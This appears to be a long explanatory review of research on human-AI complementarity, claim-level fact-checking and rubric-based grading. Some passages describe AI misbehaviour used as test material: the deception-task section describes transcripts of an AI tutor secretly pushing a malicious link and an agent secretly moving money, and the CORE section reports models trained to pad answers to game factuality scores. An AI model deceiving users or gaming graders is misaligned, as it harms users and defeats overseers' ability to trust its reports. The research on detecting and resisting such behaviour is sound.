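Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how much of an AI assistant's work to show people. The task was to decide whether individual sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The assistant split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time on average, and the majority vote of their answers was right 80.6% of the time.

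"Complementarity" in the title means that people and AI together do better than either alone. This requires people to be right in some cases where the AI is wrong. Jain and colleagues found such cases by measuring how consistent the assistant's verdicts were over 50 attempts. On the 280 sentences where it was least consistent, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time.

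The researchers then gave separate groups of people different parts of the assistant's output. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individuals without help scored 69.3%. Showing them the search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, the only significant improvement among nine kinds of assistance. People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts did better where the assistant was right but significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. The quotations alone helped where the assistant was right and did no harm where it was wrong.

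One group saw an argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not, much like a single round of debate. The arguments neither helped nor misled people, who may have ignored them because there was so much text.

When the assistant decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of unaided people decided the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when the people voting had quotations to help them. Part of that increase may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. By then, quotations no longer helped, and seeing the assistant's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate than those without help.

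### Handing people the uncertain pieces

A system can ask people only the sub-questions that the model is unsure about, instead of showing them the assistant's evidence. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026). They assembled 1,886 items from nine sources and collected unaided answers from 420 lay people. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

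In the delegation condition, the model split each item into an average of about nine sub-questions, answered them and gave each answer a confidence score. People answered the sub-questions that scored below 0.8, about a fifth of the total. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. This resembles amplification with the roles reversed, since the model chooses the sub-questions and a person answers some of them.

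The researchers tested delegation with 59 participants, and only on items where the model had low confidence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 122 items they kept for testing. For people alone and for delegation, the answer is a majority vote.

| Task | Items | People alone | Model alone | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (looking up facts) | 20 | 45.0 | 30.0 | 55.0 |
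| QuALITY (reading long stories) | 16 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 11 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 28.3 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 8.3 |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 57.1 | 85.7 | 0.0 |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 0.0 |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
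| All | 122 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 29.5 |

Compared with people working alone, delegation gained 10 points on FACTS Search, 25 on QuALITY and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam. With so few items, these are small differences. The gains on FACTS Search and Humanity's Last Exam each amount to two more correct answers.

The gains also had different causes. On FACTS Search, people answered almost half of the sub-questions, and the combined result beat both people alone and the model alone. Many FACTS Search questions required finding several facts separately and combining them. On QuALITY, people received only 0.5% of the sub-questions, and the final score was the same as the model's own. Delegation beat unaided readers there mainly because the model answered nearly all the sub-questions.

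GPQA accuracy fell by 41.7 percentage points, from six correct answers to one. The item that delegation got right was a chemical synthesis with sequential steps. Others required people to satisfy several constraints at once, such as finding a molecular structure that fit both the molecule's symmetry and its measured spectrum. On some items, the model answered every sub-question with high confidence and passed none to people, yet the final answer was wrong.

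On the deception tasks, people had to judge from a transcript whether an AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious. Xu and colleagues summarise the result as no gain from delegation, but their detailed figures show that the number of correct judgements fell from nine out of 17 when people worked unaided to none with delegation.

This happened because the model had split up the topic of each conversation instead of the question about it. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The model produced ten sub-questions on topics such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 sub-questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. None of the sub-questions was about whether the assistant was doing anything suspicious,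 so answering them all correctly would not have answered the original question.

On the full test set of 952 items, the best way of combining delegation with the model's own answers scored 69.2%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. No method gained more than 0.4 points, and the researchers estimated they had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small. All the participants were lay people, so experts might have done better, particularly on GPQA.

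Xu and colleagues also tested people who saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations. When the model's answer was wrong, these people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. The researchers suggest that delegation carries less risk of over-reliance because people answer sub-questions without seeing the model's answers. However, they describe an interface that displays the model's proposed answer with each sub-question. If people saw those answers, the comparison doesn't support that explanation.

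### Keeping the question in view

Shi, Christ and colleagues tried to fix the problem with the deception tasks in a larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026). It reports results from 416 people and 3,957 items, most of them related to AI safety. Rishub Jain worked on this study and the previous two. In the revised version of delegation, Gemini 3 Flash first stated the overall aim and then explained how each sub-question related to it. People could edit the model's suggested answers, had to fill in the ones it left blank, and reviewed the final answer.

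Accuracy on deception tasks did not collapse this time. On SHADE-Arena, individual people averaged 56.0% accuracy without help and 68.6% with delegation. On Liar's Bench, which asks whether an assistant's last message is deceptive, the figures were 45.8% and 47.9%. The items and the model were different from before, but the results fit the idea that the earlier sub-questions failed because they had lost their connection to the aim of the task.

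Across all items, three-person groups were 62.5% accurate without help and 64.5% accurate with delegation. With delegation, their accuracy was 11.5 points higher on items that Gemini got right by itself, but lower on items that Gemini got wrong (21.8%, compared with 36.2% without help).

The loss matters more for oversight, because a human check helps only when the person is right and the model is wrong. Unaided groups could have corrected Gemini on 13.2% of all items, and the lower accuracy with delegation implies a drop to about 8%. Accuracy was also lower with delegation on unsafe instructions for household robots. Unaided groups judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans correctly, compared with 84.9% for groups with delegation.

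People often had few sub-questions left to answer themselves. On a set of questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96% of the sub-questions, so most people were reviewing its answers. One item from another set asked which of two chatbot replies a user would prefer. The model's answers to the sub-questions pointed towards the second reply, and all three people who saw them chose it. All three people who worked without the model's help had chosen the first, as had the user. A person who agrees with each of the model's sub-answers may feel that they have judged the question independently when they have only followed the model's reasoning.

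Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unaided answers in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. Some of the differences may therefore be due to who took part.

### Which tasks divided well

The tasks that divided best had pieces that people could check separately and results that were easy to combine. The repaired programs are the clearest case, because each function had a stated job and the tests showed whether the whole program worked. Xu and colleagues also found a gain on questions made up of several independent lookups, but it did not recur in the follow-up. Groups there scored 80.4% without help and 76.7% with delegation on the test items from FACTS Search, although the assistant could not search the web.

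The pieces of one question in the follow-up depended on one another, although it looked like a chain of lookups. It asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a certain Danish film producer, without naming either. The answer was Nicolas Winding Refn, which one of the three unaided people found. With delegation, the model's sub-questions started each person from a different candidate, such as a producer born in 1863 or a director born in 1909. The three people each named a different wrong director, even though the model's own final answer was correct. No one could confirm that a birth year was the right one until they knew who the other two Danes were.

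Logic puzzles caused similar trouble in Xu and colleagues' study. The model translated each character's statement into formal logic, which was easy, but did not include a sub-question about which combination of statements could be true. This left the hardest part of the puzzle for the final step, which involved no person. The difficult GPQA questions also required combining several constraints. In the deception tasks and Ought's film reviews, the answer often depended on how the parts of a text fit together, and individual parts could look harmless or misleading.

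People may not be able to tell in advance whether a way of dividing up a task will help. Wen and colleagues showed participants two ways of dividing a program and asked which would be easier to repair. Participants chose correctly 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4 chose correctly 78.1% of the time after seeing examples of how earlier repairs had gone. Asking graders which set of sub-questions they prefer is therefore a poor substitute for having them try each set on work with known faults.

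## How are long answers checked claim by claim?

Fact-checking is easier to split into separate parts than most of the tasks in those experiments. A checker can look up where someone was born without reading the rest of their biography, and combining the results is mostly counting. Language models can now do every step, so they can score a long answer's factual accuracy without a person reading it.

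### A biography in eight claims

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist, born in Warsaw in 1867. She won two Nobel Prizes. She shared the first, in 1903, with Pierre Curie and Albert Einstein."

The checker first splits the answer into atomic claims, each with one piece of information. It rewrites each claim to make sense without the others, because phrases such as "the first" are unclear out of context. It then searches for evidence and marks each claim as supported or not.

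| Claim | Mark |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was a physicist. | Supported |
| Marie Curie was a chemist. | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | Supported |
| Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. | Supported |
| Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize in 1903. | Supported |
| Marie Curie shared her first Nobel Prize with Pierre Curie. | Supported |
| Marie Curie shared her first Nobel Prize with Albert Einstein. | Not supported |

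The other winner in 1903 was Henri Becquerel. Factual precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports, here 7/8, or 87.5%.

The score depends partly on how the checker splits the answer into claims. If it kept "physicist and chemist", "in Warsaw in 1867" and the two co-winners each as a single claim, the same biography would have five claims, one of them wrong, and would score 80%. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) confirmed that such choices affect scores in practice, so two precision figures are comparable only if the same method produced them. Models seem to split simple texts fairly reliably. In a hand check of 410 claims that a model had extracted, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found one that misstated the original and 13 that made no sense alone. The model had missed only three claims.

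### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) turned this procedure into a widely used measure, *FActScore*. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check every claim against Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse to grade, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based system Perplexity 71.5%. These scores exclude refusals to answer.

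Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and uses a language model to judge whether each claim is true. With the best variant for each of the three systems, its estimates came within 1.4 percentage points of the human score. But the variant that was 0.4 points off for ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for Perplexity. An average can also be accurate when individual judgments are not, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. The automatic scores are therefore good enough for ranking models, but less useful for identifying which sentences in an answer are unreliable.

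The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It adds the rewriting step, drops claims that seem irrelevant to the question, and runs up to five searches for each remaining claim.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared FActScore and SAFE with human judgments of individual claims. Three people with full internet access judged 786 claims from biographies. FActScore matched their majority verdict on 70.0% of the claims and SAFE on 84.5%. FActScore agreed less often mainly because it checked claims only against the subject's own Wikipedia page. For example, it rejected a true claim about who directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page for one of the film's actors didn't mention the director.

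SAFE took 28 minutes and cost about 49 cents per answer. Its relevance filter removes many claims it could have checked, according to research cited in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). A later method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, so it leaves out remarks such as "she was an inspiration to millions".

People don't agree perfectly on these judgements either. In *VERISCORE* (2024), three annotators who saw the same search results all agreed on 82% of 50 claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students agreed with each other on 73.0% of 200 FActScore claims, and the small model gpt-5-nano agreed with each of them on about 77%.

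### Newer checkers and harder texts

On biographies, Zhao and colleagues made further gains with simple changes. Their checker, BAFE, searches Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only for claims that Wikipedia does not support. It matched the human majority on 89.3% of the 786 claims at about a seventh of SAFE's cost. Other successors mostly save time. VeriFastScore, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, trains one model to extract and verify all claims in roughly a single pass. *EAVer* (2026) trains an agent that groups claims by subject and searches only when its confidence in a claim in the group is low.

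Research reports are much harder to check. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 621 sentences from AI-written reports in fields such as public health and environmental engineering. SAFE marked 55.9% of them correctly, VeriScore 52.5%, and the best of the older fact-checkers 58.5%. About three in five sentences were supported, so marking every sentence "supported" would have done at least as well. The older methods erred mostly by rejecting true sentences. They read short search snippets, while the evidence for a scientific claim is often spread across a paper.

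The researchers' checker, DeepFact-Eval, uses the whole report as context, searches for documents and generates follow-up questions about the details in each document. It judges whole sentences, partly because splitting them further introduces errors. It scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. These scores may be too high, because experts had revised the correct answers after reading DeepFact-Eval's arguments. On two older datasets, it agreed with the original labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time.

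The experts were PhD-level specialists judging reports in their own fields. The researchers had hidden 143 test claims with known answers among the rest, and the experts got 60.8% of these right when working alone. Since 120 of the test claims contained planted errors, they must have missed at least 33 of the errors. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI agents, they reached 90.9%. Lay people in the delegation experiments often followed a model's wrong suggestions, but these experts usually did not. They kept a correct answer despite a wrong verdict from the agents on 13.3% of the test claims, and gave up a correct answer on 2.8%.

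### When splitting helps and when it hurts

A checker that judges a long claim as a whole can overlook a false part. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), strong evidence for two of a claim's three assertions can cause the checker to miss evidence against the third. Splitting claims into separate assertions raised the accuracy of the paper's checker by 25.8 percentage points on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, but by only 0.2 points on FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia.

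Splitting can also reduce accuracy. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tried three ways of splitting short claims from Wikipedia. A strong checker was 80.0% accurate on the whole claims and between 71.1% and 76.8% accurate after splitting. These figures average its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims. The best method raised a weaker checker's accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9%. Some pieces lost details or logical connections, contained vague references, repeated one another, or changed the original meaning.

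Hu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula:

gain = A(k_d) × (1 − E) − A(k_o) × (1 − e)

Whether splitting a claim improves accuracy depends on how much more accurate the checker is on the simpler pieces than on the whole claim, and on how much error the splitting and repeated searches introduce. Suppose a single search for the whole claim introduces no error, and a weak checker is right about 80% of whole claims and 90% of pieces. Splitting then improves accuracy if it and the repeated searches introduce less than about 11% error. For a strong checker that is right about 93% of whole claims and 95% of pieces, that error must be below about 2%.

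The best number of pieces to split a text into depends on the text. For single sentences, the checker's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

This helps explain why other results conflict. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims barely helped GPT-4, although the extra checks raised the cost to two to four times as much. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that sub-questions made accuracy worse on claims about numbers, mainly because some of them led the model to reason about side issues. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trained a model to split claims into the size that a particular checker handles best, which raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points over existing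 methods.

The evidence supplied with each part of a claim matters as much as the size of the part. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied 399 complex rumours that had spread on Twitter during breaking news, with annotators picking out the evidence for each part of a rumour. Splitting the rumours improved the verdicts significantly when each part came with its own evidence. When the model saw all the evidence repeated after every part, splitting didn't help and often made the verdicts worse. Mistakes on the parts also did less harm when the checker withheld a verdict than when it gave a wrong one.

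### Short answers and padding

Even with a perfect checker, precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. If the Curie biography stopped after its first sentence, its precision would rise from 87.5% to 100%. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

Longer answers tend to have lower precision. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. The main cause seemed to be that the model ran out of facts it could state reliably and moved on to less certain ones. Early mistakes hardly affected later sentences. Training a model only to maximise precision would therefore encourage shorter answers.

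The usual response is to add a measure of recall, meaning how much of what belongs in an answer is there. SAFE and VeriScore approximate it by counting. As *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets out for VeriScore, S is the number of supported claims and K is the number expected in a good answer, which VeriScore sets to the median across the models under comparison:

recall = min(S/K, 1)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

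If K is 14, the full Curie biography has a recall of 7/14 and an F1 of 0.64. The first sentence alone has a recall of 4/14 and an F1 of 0.44, so the full version now scores higher despite its error. The choice can also change how real models rank. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8%, but an F1 of only 73.5 with K set to 64, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

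But counting claims does not show whether they are worth making. Adding seven true but trivial claims, such as "Marie Curie was a person", would raise the biography's precision to 14/15, its recall to 1 and its F1 to 0.97, even though it would still wrongly list Einstein among the winners.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that a model can easily learn this kind of padding. They trained the small model Mistral 7B, and the much older and weaker GPT-2, to write biographies full of either obvious or repeated facts. They scored the biographies with and without a filter called Core. The table gives factual precision in per cent.

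| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0 | 36.2 | 84.8 | 29.6 |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0 | 21.9 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2 | 0.7 | 70.3 | 0.4 |

Core filters an answer's claims after they are split and before they are checked. Without this filter, GPT-2 outscored an ordinary Mistral model by making obvious claims. Core never keeps two claims if one implies the other, which removes repetition. It also gives each claim c a weight of −log P(c | H), where H is a list of things true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists". A claim that follows from the list has a probability near 1 and a weight near zero, so Core discards it. Core then keeps the set of claims with the highest total weight, and only these count towards precision.

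The filter also catches answers that hedge by listing every possibility. "The coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails" would normally score 50%, but Core checks the combined claim that the coin lands both ways and gives no credit. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that Core prevents every way of inflating a score. Core also can't detect missing facts, because it checks only the claims in the answer.

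Detecting omissions requires a list of what the answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds one from documents retrieved for the question, then measures how many of the important facts the answer covers. This makes fact-checking similar to rubric-based grading. But a fixed list doesn't suit every question. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) points out that someone who asks for dishes made with a certain ingredient needs enough examples, but no particular dish has to be among them. An answer about the history of an invention can include the right milestones and still be wrong because they are out of order.

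### True statements, false story

An account can also mislead by changing the order of events. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) give the example of a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, and she later breaks up with him and goes out with John. If a retelling puts the outing with John first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, which shifts some of the blame onto Amy even though every event happened.

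The researchers built a benchmark of such stories, called MontageLie, from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A model broke each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new narrative in which they happened in that order. The model wrote four false versions of each summary, ranging from heavily to barely reordered. The checkers could compare each version with the original book text or transcript.

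The benchmark measures how often a checker scores a true summary above a false one, so guessing gives 50%. FActScore scored 50.5%, and the best existing method that checks a text piece by piece reached 56.6%. GPT-4o-mini, the same model that ran FActScore in this test, reached 64.2% when it judged each text whole. Splitting the texts had removed the information that distinguished the true summaries from the false ones. Whole-text grading was still poor, though the benchmark tested only fairly small models, none of them at today's frontier.

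Zheng and colleagues' remedy, DoveScore, keeps the separate checks and adds one for order. It divides claims into events and descriptions, checks each claim, and then compares the order of the correct events in the two texts:

DoveScore = α × S_E × S_O + (1 − α) × S_D

S_E and S_D are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, S_O measures how well the order matches, and α is the share of claims that are events. A story made up entirely of true events scores 0.5 instead of 1 if half of the pairs are in the wrong order. DoveScore reached 65.3% overall, barely above GPT-4o-mini's whole-text judgement. On the most lightly reordered stories it reached 57.9%, slightly below the best whole-text grader.

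## How is a rubric turned into a score, and how accurately do graders apply it?

FActScore and similar measures count every claim equally, so a wrong birth year lowers the score as much as a wrong drug dose. A rubric's writer can instead weight each criterion by its importance.

### From marks to a score

Suppose the rubric for the man on warfarin has these weights:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
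| Warns that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | +5 |
| Names signs of bleeding that call for urgent care | +3 |
| Gives the maximum daily dose of any painkiller it recommends | +2 |
| Tells the man to stop taking warfarin without consulting his doctor | −4 |

Mahmoud and colleagues give a reply points for each desired criterion it meets and for each fault it avoids:

R = (D + A) / T

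D is the total weight of the desired criteria that the reply meets, A is the total weight of the faults it avoids, and T is the total of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. Here T is 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 14. Suppose a reply warns about ibuprofen and gives the maximum dose but names no signs of bleeding. It scores (5 + 2 + 4)/14 = 11/14 if it avoids telling the man to stop taking warfarin, but only (5 + 2)/14 = 7/14 if it tells him to stop.

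HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, uses a different rule, which Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) set out in *JHealthBench-L*. It subtracts penalties and divides by the positive weights only:

H = (D − F) / P

F is the total penalty for the faults in the reply, and P is the total of the positive weights, here 10.

| Reply | Mahmoud and colleagues' rule | HealthBench rule |
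|---|---|---|
| Warns about ibuprofen and gives the dose | 11/14 (0.79) | 7/10 (0.7) |
| Does the same but tells the man to stop taking warfarin | 7/14 (0.5) | 3/10 (0.3) |
| Is empty | 4/14 (0.29) | 0/10 (0) |
| Only tells the man to stop taking warfarin | 0/14 (0) | −4/10 (−0.4) |

For any one rubric, the two rules rank replies the same way. If N is the total weight of the faults, then R = (P × H + N) / (P + N), so a higher H always means a higher R. The choice of rule matters more when someone averages scores over many questions. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' rule, for instance, even an empty reply earns points on any question whose rubric lists faults to avoid. Every weight in their training data was positive, so both rules would have given the same scores there.

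Under either rule, good points can make up for a dangerous one. The reply that tells the man to stop taking warfarin still scores 0.5 under one formula and 0.3 under the other. A heavier penalty would lower both scores, but the rubric's writer has to choose it in advance. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria for each case, adds a threshold, so a reply gets no credit unless it covers enough of the criteria. This stops replies from earning marks for a few easy points, but a reply could pass the threshold and still contain something dangerous.

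Both formulas treat the grader's marks as correct, so a single wrong mark can also change the score a great deal. Suppose the reply that scored 11/14 says "see a doctor if anything seems wrong", and the grader accepts this as naming the signs of bleeding. The score rises to 14/14, the same as for a reply that met every criterion.

### HealthBench and the physicians behind it

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and assigned each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A reply might gain seven points for saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one.

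In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues used the physicians' criteria to assess the AI Overviews that Google displays above its search results. Their coders had no clinical expertise and there were 41,180 criteria to mark, so they had GPT-4.1 do the marking, as OpenAI had done. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. These figures depend on whether GPT-4.1 applies the criteria as a physician would.

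OpenAI tested this by asking physicians to mark replies against 34 of the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' marks. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader cannot do well by marking everything as met. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, slightly higher than the 0.681 the physicians scored against one another.

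This is a lower standard than it sounds, because the physicians often disagreed. They made 60,896 marks on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a reply and a criterion, and usually two physicians marked each case. They agreed on 77.5% of cases, which is not much higher than chance. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases.

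Few of the physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and removing seven outliers' votes barely changed the disagreement rate. The wording of particular criteria also explained little of the disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving graders clearer conversations could therefore reduce disagreement, although missing context and ambiguous phrasing account for only about 3% of its variation.

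The Japanese version of HealthBench had a similar result. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 of the conversations and their criteria to Japanese medicine, for example by replacing foreign emergency numbers and drugs. Pairs of physicians almost always agreed that the criteria were sound, but when they applied them to a model's replies, they agreed on 75.6% of 911 marks. Cohen's kappa was 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

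HealthBench scores can change substantially with a different grader. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version in a UK government software collection, uses the cheaper GPT-4o-mini to grade. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205 on a subset of hard questions in this version, compared with 0.02 in OpenAI's results. On the full question set, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.505 instead of 0.60. Some of the difference may be chance, since the comparison used only 250 questions and newly generated replies. Even so, HealthBench scores are safest to compare when the grader is the same. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) also found a significant difference between HealthBench results graded by GPT-4.1 and by Gemini, though not between the other pairs of graders it tried.

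The scores also do not directly measure clinical skill. Physicians writing replies without AI scored 0.13, while OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 0.49. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness, so a short reply that a doctor would consider adequate may miss many points.

In 2026 OpenAI released a later version, HealthBench Professional, which tests models on real conversations with clinicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported that GPT-5.4 beat doctors on it, even when the doctors had unlimited time and internet access. GPT-5.4 is also the recommended grader, so it could be used to grade its own answers.

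### PaperBench and criteria that require tools

A long technical project needs far more criteria than a medical reply. In OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent tries to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper by writing all the code from scratch. Its rubrics for 20 papers, written with the help of the papers' authors, contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria in total. Marking one attempt by hand took tens of hours.

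Each rubric is a tree of requirements. The researchers divided each requirement until they estimated that an expert could check every piece in under 15 minutes. The grader marks only these smallest pieces. Every other requirement gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the top is the final result.

Suppose a paper has two main results, with weights of 2 and 1. The first result has three equally weighted criteria, which check that the agent wrote the right code, that the code ran, and that its output matched the paper. An agent that writes and runs the code but gets the wrong output scores 2/3 for this result. If it does nothing towards the second, its total is (2 × 2/3 + 1 × 0)/3, or 44%. The agent gets this credit for progress even though it reproduced neither result, so the score is not the share of the paper's findings that it reproduced. Starace and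 colleagues chose this design so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

To automate the grading, Starace and colleagues gave a model the paper, the rubric, one criterion and the ten most relevant files from the agent's work. They checked several models against human grades on five partial reproductions. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an average F1 of 0.83 for about $66 per paper, and o1 reached 0.84 for about $830. GPT-4o scored 0.73, GPT-4o-mini 0.59 and random grading 0.49. They consider o3-mini a reasonable substitute for a human grader but less accurate than an expert, and they had not tested it on work designed to fool it.

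PaperBench also has a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only whether the code looks right, without running it. Grading with it costs about $10 per paper. For o1, however, scores on the variant correlated only weakly with scores on the full test (r = 0.48). The criteria about running the code and matching the results evidently add information that reading the code does not provide.

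A criterion can be short and clear but still take a lot of work to check. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, using 24 investment-banking tasks in which AI agents produced spreadsheets, slides and other files. Each task's rubric had 67 to 128 criteria. About a fifth of the criteria mainly required the grader to recalculate a figure from its inputs. Others required it to follow a number from one file to another or check that a chart used the right colours.

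Two bankers marked all 2,464 criteria and agreed on 92.1% of them (kappa 0.82), much closer agreement than the physicians reached. One likely reason is that a banker can open the spreadsheet and check whether a total is right, while many HealthBench criteria require a judgment about what a good reply should do. Borgohain and Mariathas classed about 70% of the distinct criteria in the physicians' test as requiring such a judgment. The studies also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

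Gandalf is a grader that can open the files, run calculations and choose what to inspect. The researchers compared it with three existing graders, including one that reads only a record of the agent's actions and another that reads text extracted from the files. They calculated each grader's F1 score on the unmet criteria, which made up about a third of all criteria. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf scored 0.864, compared with 0.852 for the best existing grader, and cost a fifth as much. With GPT-5.4 models, Gandalf led by more than 0.12. On a second set of office tasks, the grader that reads only the record came close to Gandalf, while the one that reads extracted text fell behind. The evidence a grader needs depends on the work, so a grader that does well in one setting may do poorly in another.

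### Which way graders err

Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate training graders against a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The candidates and the panel marked the same replies by a small model to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. A false credit is a criterion that the candidate marked as met but most of the panel marked as unmet, and a false rejection is the reverse. The figures are percentages of all criteria.

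| Grader | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False credits, medicine | False credits, science | False rejections, medicine | False rejections, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0 | 90.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
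| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Every grader gave more false credits than false rejections, and the weakest graders were far more lenient than the panel. The direction of the errors matters more than their number because, as in fact-checking, errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total, but a tendency to give credit too easily does not. On the science questions, GPT-4o-mini marked 15.4 percentage points more of the criteria as met than the panel did, compared with 3.1 points more for GPT-OSS-120B. Adding more criteria of the same kind would not reduce this gap, and it can grow if a model in training learns to produce answers that earn false credits.

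Some of the marking instructions are easy to misapply. A grader must mark a criterion with several parts as "not met" if any part is missing, unless the parts are only examples introduced by a phrase such as "for example". If a criterion describes a fault, such as being too wordy, the grader must mark it as "not met" for a concise reply, even though that result is good for the reply.

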